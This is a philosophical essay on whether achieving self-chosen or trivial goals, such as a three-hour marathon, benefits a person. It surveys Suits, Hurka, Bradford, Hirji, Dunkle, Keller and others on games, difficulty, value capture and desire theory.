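The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks the definition is too broad. Courts aim to prevent crime, and their rules make this harder by forbidding them to punish innocent people. He argues that Suits would have to call just punishment a game. But a judge would be delighted if crime and trials both stopped, whereas a golfer would not be if balls began rolling into cups by themselves. Judges follow the rules because it is wrong to punish the innocent, so they don't have a player's attitude.

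Many substitute goals are not games, because the people pursuing them would accept an easier way to reach them. A scientist who chose malaria research because she needed something to do would still welcome any shortcut to a cure, and a coin collector may be as happy to inherit the last coin as to hunt it down. Suits's analysis fits the runner and the crossword solver who chooses not to look up the answers, but the scientist's goal needs a different defence.

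### A world with only games left

Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that scholars of games mostly cite Suits's book for its short definition. But Suits also made an argument about work, which Ridge quotes. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival. They also try to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, ideally none. So the ideal of prudence, like that of preventive medicine, is to have nothing left to do. If necessary work were the only thing worth doing, complete success at it would leave us with nothing worth doing.

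Suits imagined this success as a Utopia in which nobody lacks any material good and computers hold all knowledge. Growing wheat and doing research would be pointless as work. Games would still be worth playing because players set their own obstacles, and people could even farm or do science as a game. Suits concluded that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity left, and so must be central to the ideal of human existence.

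This conclusion seems too strong. Two friends can enjoy listening to a string quartet without any shortages or obstacles. Ridge concludes more modestly that games are an unusually resilient source of value. A doctor loses her challenge when the disease disappears, but chess would still be challenging if everyone had enough to eat. Ridge finds this hopeful, since it would be depressing if people needed disease and natural disasters to live worthwhile lives.

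Suits's book ends with the Grasshopper's vision of a Utopia where most people can't bear the thought that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the ones machines supply, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines, and everyone forgets that carpentry and science had become games. If someone told them the truth, they would feel that their whole lives had been for nothing.

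Kaczynski could have cited this story, since even Suits, who defends games, imagines people deceiving themselves rather than living without necessary work. But the Utopians would feel ashamed only because they believe work has to be useful to count. Suits's argument about prudence is a reason to doubt that belief, and their carpentry was just as skilful when they knew it was a game.

Suits's Utopians may still have been missing something, because nobody needed their work the way a family without a house needs a carpenter. If being needed is good for people, a life of games lacks one good thing but can still contain others. Suits invented the story, so we would need evidence from real people to know how they feel when nobody needs their work.

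### The usefulness of having ends

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a defence that also covers the malaria scientist. We usually think that means get their value from ends, as when exercise is worth something to a woman because she wants to be healthy. Frankfurt argued that ends can also be valuable because of the means they call for. Someone who wanted nothing for its own sake would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and would be bored. Frankfurt took boredom seriously because a bored person's attention fades and less and less seems important to her. People need purposeful activity, which requires ends to work toward. So a final end, which we value for itself, is also useful because it gives us something to do.

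A person choosing between ends may therefore reasonably ask how each would occupy her. Suppose a retired engineer wants to help his village. He could pay for the new roof the library needs by writing a cheque, or he could spend ten years restoring a derelict steam pump. Even if the roof matters more, the work itself gives him a reason to take on the pump, whether or not anyone needs it. Some ends provide poor occupation because the work is dull or costs too much.

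O'Connor (2013), in *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution*, argues that philosophers have assumed without good reason that people need ends. He describes idleness as restful, usually pleasant and only vaguely purposeful, with a feeling of drift and freedom from compulsion. Kant held that no rational being could will that everyone live idly, as he supposed the South Sea Islanders did. O'Connor suspects that a work ethic lies behind such arguments. He also criticises Frankfurt's earlier writing on caring, in which a life of passing desires has "no continuing subject", though someone who spends an afternoon doing little remains the same person.

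O'Connor claims only that nobody has shown idleness to be a failure, not that it is a better way to live. If he is right, some people could live well without final ends to keep them busy, and pressing hobbies on them would be a mistake. But the runner and the engineer want something to work at. Frankfurt's argument gives people like them a good reason to take up a goal, even if it doesn't show that everyone must have one.

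### Caring about a goal one picked

Frankfurt's argument works only if the engineer comes to care about the pump, since a project that leaves him indifferent won't keep boredom away. But he took up the pump in order to have a project. Kaczynski thought a clear-headed person could not feel much purpose in such work, because he would know why he had adopted it.

Philosophers call the difficulty of getting pleasure by aiming at it the paradox of hedonism. In 1981 Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, described a wider class of states that are hard to reach by aiming at them, which he called states that are essentially by-products. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep keeps himself awake, and nobody becomes spontaneous by obeying an order to be spontaneous. Elster thought that taking part in politics may educate citizens, but only if they take part in order to get something decided.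 Absorption in a project looks like another by-product. It comes to people who care how the project turns out, so someone who wants only the absorption seems to have the wrong motive for getting it.

People can sometimes reach such states indirectly. The insomniac can take a pill. Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to go to mass and behave as believers do, expecting that belief would follow.

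Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides on surgery and goes to medical school, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. She chose surgery because she wanted a career, but this need not be her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz calls the wish to settle on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

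Once Kate has settled on surgery, she no longer has the goal of finding a career, but she can still care about surgery. If she had instead become a surgeon purely for prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason left to operate.

Schmidtz's distinction also shows how the runner could come to differ from Heathwood's skier, who wants snow only for her trip. The runner wanted something to work at, and she had that as soon as she took up the marathon. If she now wants to achieve her target time for its own sake, she is like Kate, and a desire theorist can count her success as a benefit to her.

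The change isn't guaranteed, and Schmidtz admits that some people go on pursuing their careers just to make money or keep busy. People also can't simply decide to care. A person who wants someone to love has to spend time with a particular person and grow into the commitment. But people can choose a goal partly because they expect to become attached to it. A student who is lukewarm about every subject may sensibly choose the one she thinks she will come to love.

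Schmidtz also sees the modern ease of survival very differently from Kaczynski. In his view, people who struggle to feed their children have neither the time nor the need to ask what they are living for. When survival becomes easy, they need something else to aim at, or they may wonder what they are surviving for. Survival thus gives people a reason to acquire further ends, which strengthen their will to live by giving them a reason to survive. Schmidtz quotes the philosopher Sarah Broadie, who thought that people enjoy doing things well so naturally that they "set up all sorts of trivial ends" for the satisfaction of achieving them.

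People can come to care about the outcome of a card game in five minutes, whereas Kate's attachment to surgery took years. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) with the idea of "striving play". In Hurka's summary (*How Much Are Games Like Art?*, 2021), a striving player cares about winning, perhaps intensely, but adopts this goal only temporarily, in order to go through the process of pursuing it, and loses interest in winning when the game ends. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends.

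Nguyen gives good examples of people playing this way. In Twister, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. The fall is the best part, but it is funny only if everyone was trying to stay up. So the players have to try to win, though they play mostly for the falls. In another example, a couple are evenly matched at a board game. The husband tries as hard as he can to win each game, but he doesn't secretly read a strategy guide that would let him win every time, because the games would become dull.

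This answers the puzzle about by-products, at least for games. The husband doesn't have to try to become absorbed while he plays. He decides to play because he enjoys the struggle, and then the rules and the score give him something else to think about.

Hurka objects that striving play describes many players too simply. Golfers often want to face pressure, but most people feel little of it unless they have something at stake outside the game, so amateurs play for money. Hurka quotes the golfer Lee Trevino, who said that pressure is playing for five dollars with two in your pocket. Such players value the pressure as part of the struggle, but they can't get it if they stop caring about the result as soon as the game ends.

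The objection also applies to the runner. She cared about her time for four years, and her training partner may be upset for months about finishing in 3:00:20. Neither treats the three-hour mark as disposable. They are more like Kate, though a person can start as a striving player and become more like her.

If a striving player values only the struggle, winning adds nothing to what she wanted, so the couple can have an equally good evening whoever wins. Likewise, if the two runners valued only the struggle, the partner also got everything she wanted. Nguyen gives a good defence of choosing a goal for the sake of pursuing it, but striving play alone gives no reason to think that achieving the goal is a further benefit. Schmidtz leaves more room for such a benefit, because a person who has come to want the goal for itself gets something she wants when she reaches it.

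### What is good in a game

Philosophers who think games can be worth playing for their own sake disagree about why. Hurka holds that good games are difficult, and that doing difficult things is an achievement valuable in itself.

Tasioulas thinks that the basic good in most games is play. Pensioners at bingo and children playing blind man's buff are not achieving much, and he suspects that people who praise games as achievements are applying the work ethic to play. Ridge describes Tasioulas's version of the grass-counting example, in which Joe counts the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year. He works by hand, without help, for twelve hours a day, and fasts every other day. He finds the task fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it. He becomes so good that he can count and remember ten times as many lawns as an amateur. The task is difficult, but Tasioulas sees almost no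 value in it.

Tasioulas then changes the story so that Joe counts grass for fun, on no more than seven days a year and without endangering his health. Other people compete with him, and they hold an annual festival. His skill begins to look like a valuable achievement. According to Tasioulas, difficulty has value only when the activity already has some other value, which in games is usually play.

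Ridge accepts that something else must make the activity worthwhile, but he doesn't think it has to be play. He defines play as unscripted activity that people do for the fun of it, and a bored professional footballer may not be playing in this sense. On Ridge's view, the footballer's success could still be valuable because he scores a beautiful goal or because the training keeps him fit. The value of an achievement can also make enjoying it more valuable. A chess player who wins with a beautiful combination has achieved something worthwhile, and because she loves the game for its difficulty and beauty, her enjoyment is better for being enjoyment of something good.

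Ridge tests his view on a man who grew his fingernails for 66 years, to a total length of more than nine metres. The man could no longer open his left hand and was in constant pain. Many people admire his perseverance. Ridge agrees that perseverance is a virtue, but he thinks the value lies in the man's character, which the man would have had without growing the nails. Someone could reply that using a virtue has value as well as having it, and Ridge admits that reasonable people can disagree here.

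Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, accepts that difficulty is one source of value in games but adds the experience of freedom. Nobody has to play, and players know this. Many games also leave them a lot of choice. In Pictionary there are many ways to draw a word, whereas a checkers expert may feel forced into every move. Players also see their decisions through to the end. A person trying to save the canals of Venice may never find out whether she has succeeded, but a go player knows the result the same evening, and a bad move harms nobody. Gingerich's favourite case is *The Quiet Year*, in which players map a community after an apocalypse and make up its story. He thinks it is much easier than chess but gives players more freedom, and is more valuable in that respect.

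Gingerich says players get this experience partly because they aren't trying to get anything of further value, which makes the experience much like one of Elster's by-products. The runner has some of this experience. She chose her target and could give it up tomorrow, though once the race starts, she decides little except her pace.

*Freedom, Desire, and Necessity* defends a stricter view, on which a person acts autonomously only if she does something at least partly for its own sake. Hard circumstances can take away her autonomy, just as other people's threats can. A runner who trains partly because she loves running may be acting autonomously. Kaczynski thought he was freest when he provided for his own survival, but on this view he was not acting autonomously if he dragged poles to his cabin only because he needed the fuel.

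The runner's partner trained as freely as she did and had as much fun, so if success makes a difference, it must do so through something other than play or freedom. Tasioulas and Ridge both allow that achievement can add value once the activity is worthwhile for some other reason. Running keeps people fit and many enjoy it, so on Ridge's view the runner's success could well be good in itself.

Ridge also explains why players seldom mention this benefit. Someone who is asked why she plays chess will talk about the beauty of the game or say that she likes a challenge. She is unlikely to say that she wants achievements, which would sound rather self-absorbed. Her wish for a challenge gives her a reason to play even if she loses. People who care about her can see the value of achievement more easily, as a parent does when choosing activities for a child. So the runner could benefit from succeeding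 even though she never thought about it and simply wanted to beat three hours.

### When the score takes over

So far we have assumed that the person chose her goal and can drop it when it stops serving her. Nguyen worries about cases where this stops being true. He calls it "value capture" when a person starts with rich and subtle values, meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to base her decisions on that version instead. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring mainly about steps. Law school applicants who had their own ideas about what they wanted from a legal education start wanting the highest-ranked school.

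Scores are part of what makes games attractive. In ordinary life we have to weigh our work against our friends and our health, and we often can't tell how well we are doing. In a game we know exactly what to aim for, and we can be single-minded because the game will end and the score will stop mattering. A step counter or a ranking gives us the same clarity but has no set end.

Value capture can look like surrogation, but it doesn't require the confusion of a manager who mistakes a survey score for customer satisfaction. A person can understand that steps are not health and still have stopped caring about anything except steps.

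Suppose another runner starts because she likes the river in the mornings and the two friends who run with her. Then she gets a watch that scores every run. Within a year she has stopped running with her friends, who are too slow, and has switched from the river to a flat road beside a warehouse, where her scores are higher. She now wants high scores for their own sake and gets them.

A desire theorist who counts whatever a person wants for its own sake has to say that each high score benefits the runner with the watch. That may be true, but she has also lost the river and her friends' company, and these losses may well be larger. The change in her motives resembles Kate's, since both women came to want something for its own sake that they hadn't wanted at first. But Kate acquired a career goal where she had none, whereas the runner already had good reasons to run, and the score replaced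 them. The manufacturer, not the runner, decided what the score should measure, and it used one formula for every customer.

The three-hour mark is also simple, public and the same for everybody, so it could capture someone in the same way. It has captured the marathon runner if she can no longer skip a Sunday session to visit her sister without feeling that she has wasted the day. She can want very badly to break three hours without any such loss if she still runs for other reasons and could give up the target when it began to displace them.

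## Difficulty as the source of an achievement's value

Some philosophers think that reaching a hard goal is valuable even when the goal itself is trivial. For example, nobody gains anything merely by being across a finish line within three hours, but running there in that time is hard, so on this view doing so is valuable. Hurka defended the view in his half of *Games and the Good* (2006), which he wrote with Tasioulas.

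Hurka says that making a new business succeed is a greater achievement than making a single sale, and that for most people tying a shoelace is not an achievement at all. He thinks these differ mainly in difficulty. Difficulty may explain which successes we call achievements, but not why they are worth having.

Hurka turns to Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which stimulates a person's brain to give her the pleasure of any activity she likes. A woman on the machine may believe that she is climbing Everest, but she isn't. Hurka thinks she lacks a rational connection to reality. People have this connection when they know something, because their belief matches the world and they have good reason for it. They also have it when they achieve something, because they make the world match their intention and had good reason to expect that they would. A hedonist will say that the woman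 lacks nothing, so the argument can persuade only people who would hesitate to use the machine.

### Counting means and ends

Hurka compares achievements using a simple model. Each goal a person reaches without relying on luck counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose the runner had to build up her endurance and learn to hold an even pace, and that each of these depended on two smaller goals, such as finishing her long runs and eating enough to recover from them. The four smallest goals count for one unit each, the two intermediate goals for three each, and the three-hour marathon for seven. The total is seventeen units, compared with seven for seven unconnected goals. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a plan can be worth more than its separate steps.

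A plan like this is also difficult. The runner can fail at any step, and she has to keep closer track when there are more of them. Hurka gives extra value to plans that call for varied skills or precise results, which are harder still. He never asks whether the goal at the top is worth anything in itself. The runner gets her seven units for the marathon because of how she reached the goal, and a taxi passenger who crossed the finish line in time would get one at most.

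Hurka's model fits chess better than running. If two weightlifters have equally good technique, the stronger one wins. Hurka admits that brute strength doesn't connect anyone rationally to reality, and he isn't sure why we value it in boxing but not in pie-eating contests. Much of the difficulty of a marathon lies in running on tired legs, so his model explains the value of a runner's planning and pacing better than the value of her endurance.

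In a later lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2023) described two factors that make an achievement significant or trivial. One is how many times, places and people the goal covers. The runner's goal is small by this measure, since it concerns one person on one morning. The other is the number and variety of the means. An assembly-line worker makes thousands of movements to earn a day's pay, but they add little because they are nearly all the same. This is also true of the counting done by Joe, Tasioulas's grass counter, so Hurka can agree that it has little value without appealing to play, as Tasioulas does. Some of the runner's training also adds little, because one long run is much like another.

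She does better on another point, because Hurka thinks that organising a long stretch of one's life around a single goal has value. Suppose the seventeen-unit plan takes four seasons. If the goal got credit in each season only for the means she used then, each season would come to six units and the whole to twenty-four, no more than if she had changed her ultimate goal every season. Hurka prefers to credit the goal in every season with all the means to it, whenever she uses them. Each season then counts for seventeen units, and the whole for sixty-eight. So someone who needs a pursuit has a reason to stick with one, though Hurka grants that a person who lives from day to day may compensate with more impressive individual projects.

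### Choosing a goal because it is hard

Difficulty can also be a player's reason for choosing a game. A professional golfer who cares only about money accepts the rules because he can't earn any without playing golf. On Hurka's account, an amateur who plays for love of the game accepts them because they make it hard to get the ball into the hole. Many philosophers have thought that if something is good, it is also good to love it for what makes it good, as when someone is pleased by a friend's happiness. If difficulty is good, the amateur therefore has two goods, a difficult activity and a love of its difficulty.

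This contradicts Kaczynski, who thought a clear-headed person would get less out of a goal once he saw why he had adopted it. If Hurka is right, a woman who tries to finish a race in three hours because it will be hard is doing something better than one who runs the same race only for prize money. But someone who just wants something to do, such as a person who takes up jigsaw puzzles to fill the evenings and would have been as happy with easy ones, doesn't get the second good.

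Hurka calls his view of value "modern" and contrasts it with Aristotle's. Aristotle thought that if an activity aims at a further goal, its value must come from that goal. On this view, driving to Toronto (Hurka's example) is worth doing only for the sake of being there. Contemplation has no further goal, so Aristotle ranked it higher. Hurka replies that an activity can need an outside goal and still get its value from the process of reaching it. He finds this idea in Marx, who expected people to go on producing things for the sake of the work after scarcity ended, and in Nietzsche, who admired people for organising their impulses around a single aim, almost regardless of what it was. Games are the clearest example, because a ball being in a hole is plainly worthless, so the value of golf must lie in getting it there.

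Even so, Hurka thinks an activity gains value from producing something good. If winning a chess tournament and freeing a nation from oppression are equally difficult, freeing the nation is the more valuable activity, even apart from its benefit to the people freed. This is why he thinks we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. By the same reasoning, a scientist who spends four equally hard years on a successful malaria vaccine achieves more than the runner. The runner's achievement lacks that extra value but can still have the value that comes from difficulty.

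### Effort and the will

Bradford's *Featured Philosop-her*, a short account of her book *Achievement* (2015), also makes difficulty central but explains it differently. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may be worthless, like being on top of Everest. Competence matters because people can work hard with no idea what they are doing. If a treasure hunter follows a dowsing rod across a desert and trips over a buried chest, the find isn't an achievement, however hard the search was.

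Bradford defines difficulty as intense effort. Dunkle (2019) explains in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* that if less intense effort also counted, watching enough mindless television would add up to something very difficult. Bradford then asks why effort should be good, since we usually avoid it. Her answer is perfectionist. She counts the will, like reason, among the characteristic human capacities. Making an effort exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason.

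In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2018) retells the example Bradford uses to support this view. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has clearly achieved more and that, since the books are equally good, this must be due to the difficulty.

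Hirji points out that Bradford's theory implies that an amputee who runs a mile may achieve as much as an elite runner who wins the Boston Marathon, if they try equally hard. It is less clear how this affects the amputee's well-being. Hirji says that she and Bradford are giving an account of what is valuable, which isn't the same as what is good for the person. But Bradford also writes that achievement is part of what makes lives go well, and most perfectionists about well-being would agree.

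### The virtuoso and the beginner

Skill poses a problem for the view that effort is what makes an achievement valuable. A virtuoso violinist may easily play a Paganini caprice that a mediocre amateur struggles through. On Bradford's theory, the virtuoso's performance isn't an achievement for him, because it takes him no great effort, while the amateur's may well be one. Bradford can reply that the virtuoso's real achievement was acquiring his skill, which took years of hard work.

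Hirji thinks this leaves something out. If the virtuoso injures his wrist just before the concert, he still has the years of training behind him, but he has achieved less than if he had played. Hurka adds that skill lets people do the same things with less effort or harder things with the same effort. On Bradford's theory, neither improvement would add any value, so the virtuoso would do better to give up the violin and take up something he is bad at.

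In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein (2017) defends the value of effort by suggesting that when we admire someone for succeeding easily, we admire his ability. He also thinks people often call an activity effortless when they only mean that they don't have to force themselves to do it. Athletes completely absorbed in a race may feel no strain while using nearly all their strength and concentration. This second point accounts for a violinist absorbed in a piece that demands his full effort, but not for one who could play it while thinking about something else.

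Von Kriegstein measures effort mainly by how much of a person's own physical and mental resources she uses. A child who swims a kilometre may spend no more energy than Michael Phelps would, but she comes much closer to her limit, which explains why the same swim is a greater achievement for her. Hurka accepts that such effort may have value, as when a disabled person manages to tie a shoelace, but he insists that doing something complex also has value, whether or not it was a struggle.

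I think Hurka is right about the virtuoso. Training is supposed to make a race go more smoothly, and it would be strange if the runner's four years of work made her success worth less by making it feel easier.

### Hirji's poets

Hirji's main objection to Bradford concerns obstacles that keep people from using their abilities. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf, in which William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith has to do housework and marry against her will. She writes a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper, and people ridicule her for it. If Judith has the harder time, Bradford's theory makes her achievement more valuable in itself than William's, and more valuable than it would have been if she had been free to write well.

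Bradford can reply that Judith showed extraordinary determination, and that William's poems are greater in other ways, such as the pleasure they have given. Hirji agrees about the determination but thinks Judith also lost the chance to be as good a poet as she could have been. William's difficulties were part of writing poetry, whereas most of Judith's came from outside and got in the way of it.

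Hirji therefore keeps the process, the product and the competence from Bradford's definition, but replaces difficulty with the condition that an achievement must test the limit of one of the person's characteristic capacities. These may include creativity and physical ability as well as reason and the will. Judith achieved a great deal by strength of will but little as a poet. The virtuoso's performance counts because his ease shows how far he has developed his musical ability, though playing a nursery rhyme would not count. Hirji admits that her account often gives no overall ranking. That seems acceptable in Judith's case, since a single score would have to leave out either her determination or her loss.

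The runner did well by this standard if her time was near the best she could manage. If she finished in 2:59:40 when she could have run 2:40, she did much less well, even though she reached her goal.

### Dunkle's competitors

Dunkle agrees with Bradford that difficulty is a matter of effort, but he measures it by the effort other people would need. A task is difficult if the average competitor would have to work harder at it than people usually work at similar tasks. The virtuoso's caprice can therefore be a valuable achievement even if he finds it easy. An experienced painter's best and most original picture can be one too, even if she finishes it with less strain than usual. Dunkle says such achievements make the person's life go better.

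Dunkle also thinks a lucky success can be an achievement. An average baseball player swings lower than he meant to, the ball arrives lower than he expected, and he hits a home run that wins the game. Dunkle counts this as a real achievement. He would even credit the man with the dowsing rod if the treasure was hard to find, though not for the effort the man wasted on the rod. People who think an achievement has to be the person's own doing will find this hard to accept.

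Whether the runner did something difficult depends largely on who her competitors are. She did if they are everyone who runs marathons, but not if they are Olympic finalists. Dunkle also allows people to compete with themselves, so someone who runs a familiar course faster than before has achieved something, while having to try unusually hard may only be a sign that she is out of shape. This seems a sensible way to think about a personal best.

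But measuring difficulty by comparison with other people has an odd consequence. Suppose runners everywhere become much fitter over the next ten years. A woman who then trains exactly as the runner did, and finishes in 2:59:40, will have achieved something less difficult by Dunkle's measure. She may well win less admiration, but it is harder to see why her life should go less well because other runners became fitter.

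### Making a task hard on purpose

The rule that marathon runners must cover the course on foot is a needless obstacle, and overcoming it can have value on all these accounts. People can also add their own obstacles. Dunkle discusses a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before starting an essay. It would be surprising if the pain made the essay a greater achievement.

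Bradford considers a milder example, washing clothes with a washboard. She accepts that this would be an achievement, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could buy better. Usually we have no reason to do laundry that way, because we have more important things to do, including more valuable achievements. Dunkle reports that Bradford responds to the example of the writer by saying that needless difficulties tend to make people less competent. That may be true, but if he writes as well in pain as he would without it, his achievement is still more valuable under her theory.

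Suppose the runner wears a heavy vest in the race and still beats three hours. Von Kriegstein gives no credit for effort that a person believes does nothing for her chances of success. If her goal was simply to beat three hours, the extra effort adds nothing, because she knew that the vest wouldn't help. If her goal was to beat three hours in a vest, the effort was necessary and it counts. Whether the effort counts therefore depends on her goal, which is right if we are asking how much of an achievement it was to reach that goal. Dunkle objects that the writer might wrongly believe that pain improves his prose, and would then get credit for it.

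In Dunkle's view, the vest adds no value unless many other runners wear one too. If they do, it becomes part of what makes the task hard, like the arbitrary rules that make it hard to hit a double in baseball. This view handles the example of the writer well, but it makes an obstacle's value depend on how many people take it on. The vest would add nothing to the achievement of the first person to run a marathon in one, unless we say that she has invented a new event and is competing with herself.

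The vest would add little value on Hurka's model, because it makes the race harder without making it much more complex. A runner who had to find her own way across a mountain range would gain more. Hirji could value the will the runner shows, but the vest would also keep her from running as fast as she could, much as the housework kept Judith from writing. I think these answers are better than Bradford's, because they don't treat all extra effort alike. A person looking for a substitute goal would do well to choose one whose obstacles bring out abilities she would like to use.

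### Difficult and evil projects

Hurka mentions in a footnote that some philosophers deny that difficulty as such is good, because a genocide is not in any way better for having been difficult. He calls the question complex and offers these critics a weaker claim, that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. This weaker claim is enough to defend games, and it covers the runner, whose aim harms nobody.

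The weaker claim still needs a reason. If a complex plan is valuable because of how its means and ends fit together, a well-planned atrocity is valuable for the same reason. One could accept this and say that the deaths matter incomparably more, but many people will object to giving the killers any credit. Hurka's point about attitudes may help, since he cites Aristotle's view that pleasure in a bad activity is itself bad. On that view, someone who enjoys carrying out an atrocity is worse for enjoying it, however skilful he is.

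Bradford's theory raises the same problem, because criminals use will and reason as much as athletes do. Kaczynski's bombings took patience, planning and skill. If exercising these capacities gives an achievement its essential value, his campaign had a lot of that value. Bradford holds that valuable products make achievements more valuable, and she could add that terrible products make them worse. She would then be judging the bombings mainly by their results, as almost everyone does.

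### The last forty seconds

The runner's training partner finished in 3:00:20 without learning that she had missed their target. If the two women tried equally hard, Bradford's theory gives their races equal value, because the partner's effort also ended in a product, a completed marathon. If the partner suffered more, the theory counts her race as the greater achievement. Hirji and Dunkle would also see little difference in value between the races, since the slower time was almost as close to the women's limits and almost as hard for others to match.

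Hurka's model makes the difference much larger. It gives no value to a top goal that a person fails to reach, so the partner loses seven of the seventeen units and keeps ten. In the later lecture, Hurka gives about half the value for competent but unsuccessful pursuit, which would leave her with thirteen and a half. Either way, she loses a good deal because the world did not come to match her intention.

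How much the partner has lost depends on how we list her goals. Hurka suggests that a professional golfer who lands the ball within ten feet of the hole may also have reached a series of less precise goals, such as landing it within twenty feet. If the partner likewise meant to beat 3:10 and 3:05 on the way to beating three hours, she reached those goals and missed only the three-hour goal.

Hirji doubts that a person's goals should affect the size of her achievement. If they did, Judith could have achieved more by wanting less, which seems perverse. But Hirji adds that a person's goals do seem to affect how much an achievement contributes to her well-being, which she treats as a separate question. Someone could agree with Hirji that the two women achieved almost the same thing and still think that the runner benefited more because she got what she was aiming for.

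## The view that achieving any goal of one's own is a benefit

If the runner benefited because she achieved her goal, it's hard to see why it should matter what the goal was. Keller accepts that it doesn't matter. On his Unrestricted View, achieving a goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is crazy, self-destructive, irrational or immoral.

Keller claims only that achieving a goal makes someone better off "in one respect", however much harm comes with it. He agrees that someone whose goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel will be better off failing, because the harm of eating it outweighs the benefit of success.

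Keller uses a series of examples to argue that some of our ordinary judgements about welfare draw distinctions only the Unrestricted View can support. To test this, suppose two men each set out to drink in every pub in Leeds within a year. Both ruin their livers and lose their jobs, and both end the year believing they have succeeded, but one of them ticked off a pub he had only walked past. On Keller's view, the man who succeeded is better off in one respect, though both would have been much better off if they had never had the idea.

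The two drinkers differ in the same way as the runner and her mistimed partner, though many people will see no difference between the drinkers. Anyone who thinks the runner gained something must therefore explain why the successful drinker didn't. The explanation can't just be that nobody needed him to visit every pub, because nobody needed a three-hour marathon either.

It is harder to accept that achieving an immoral goal is a benefit. Kaczynski got his manifesto printed by threatening to kill more people. If Keller is right, that success was good for him in one respect. An argument in Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) may help Keller. Heathwood discusses a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer and who succeeds. He says we are outraged partly because such a horrible person is doing well, and that a theory on which the terrorist was doing badly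 couldn't explain the injustice. But the terrorist also delights in his success, and his delight would be enough to explain our outrage. If he had died before learning whether his plan worked, it's much less clear that its success would have made his life go better.

According to Portmore, Keller allows that things other than achievement contribute to welfare. So the successful drinker could have been badly off overall and still have gained something by finishing. Keller also holds that an achievement contributes more when the person put more productive effort into it, meaning effort that helped bring the goal about. On this view, the runner's four years count for a good deal. But to know whether she would have done better to spend them with her family, she would also need to know how much success weighs against everything else.

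### Achieving a goal and getting what one wants

Desire-satisfaction theory also lets strange aims count, but it doesn't require the person to do anything to achieve them. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal disease. You very much want him to recover, but you never hear of him again. Years later, he recovers. The simplest desire theory implies that his recovery makes your life go better, which is hard to believe. Heathwood defends that theory against other objections but thinks it is probably false because of cases like this.

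Keller's view doesn't have this problem, because you did nothing to cure the stranger. His recovery was never even your goal, since we can make something a goal only if we believe we can do something about it. In Portmore's example, a person may want an immortal soul but can't make having one a goal.

Desire theorists can narrow the gap by looking more closely at what people want. The runner wanted to run the distance, so a taxi ride wouldn't have satisfied her desire. The theories still differ when someone would be content with a windfall. Suppose a collector has looked for the last coin in a series for twenty years, and then his aunt leaves it to him. If he wanted only a complete set, a desire theorist will say he has the whole benefit, but Keller can say he has missed the achievement of finding the coin. Many collectors would feel slightly cheated. That may show that finding a coin is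 good for a collector, or only that most collectors want to find their coins themselves, so the feeling doesn't help us choose between the theories.

The theories also measure the benefit differently. In the version Heathwood defends, the benefit depends on how strongly the person wants the thing while she has it, and on how long she has it and wants it at the same time. How long she wanted it beforehand makes no difference. He includes this condition to deal with things we long for but find disappointing once we get them, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared to Dead Sea apples that turn to ashes. If the runner stopped caring about her time as soon as she achieved it, she gets almost no benefit on Heathwood's version, even though she had wanted it for four years. For Keller, her work in those years makes the success worth more.

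Portmore thinks this is the real difference between the two approaches. Someone who counts only the desires that a person intends to fulfil, whether or not she has acted on them, is still a desire theorist. In Portmore's example, Abe wants something badly and has good reason to think that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on his TV remote once. If he gets it, he has contributed something, but it would be odd if pressing a button made the result much better for him than a windfall would have been. Portmore concludes that success benefits people to the extent that they have invested in it.

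### The person who counts blades of grass

Critics of desire theory often cite Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass. The example is also a problem for Keller's view, since the man has a goal and works hard at it.

Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, points out that Rawls reached the opposite conclusion to these critics. Rawls suggested that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is complex, which is why most people who can play both chess and checkers prefer chess. He meant the grass counter, who is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, to be an exception. Rawls would first look for some other explanation of the man's behaviour, such as neurosis. But if it really is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, Rawls says that a life arranged around counting is good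 for him.

Since this man enjoys himself, even a hedonist can agree that he is doing well. A better test of Keller's view is whether getting the count right makes the man better off. If he miscounts a lawn by one blade and never finds out, Keller must say that the man has lost something. The critics' doubts seem much stronger in this case.

Heathwood accepts that the grass counter benefits from counting, and suggests that people who call his desire pointless may mean that it lacks excellence. They can't mean that counting serves no further purpose, because the man wants to do it for its own sake. They don't seem to mean that it is bad, as the terrorist's aim is, and they can't just mean that it is morally neutral, because playing the piano and climbing rocks are too. Heathwood has some sympathy with the complaint about excellence, but he says that excellence and welfare are separate scales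 on which we rank lives. We might harm the grass counter by taking him away from his lawns, but we wouldn't want his life for our children, because we want them to do worthwhile things as well as to be well off.

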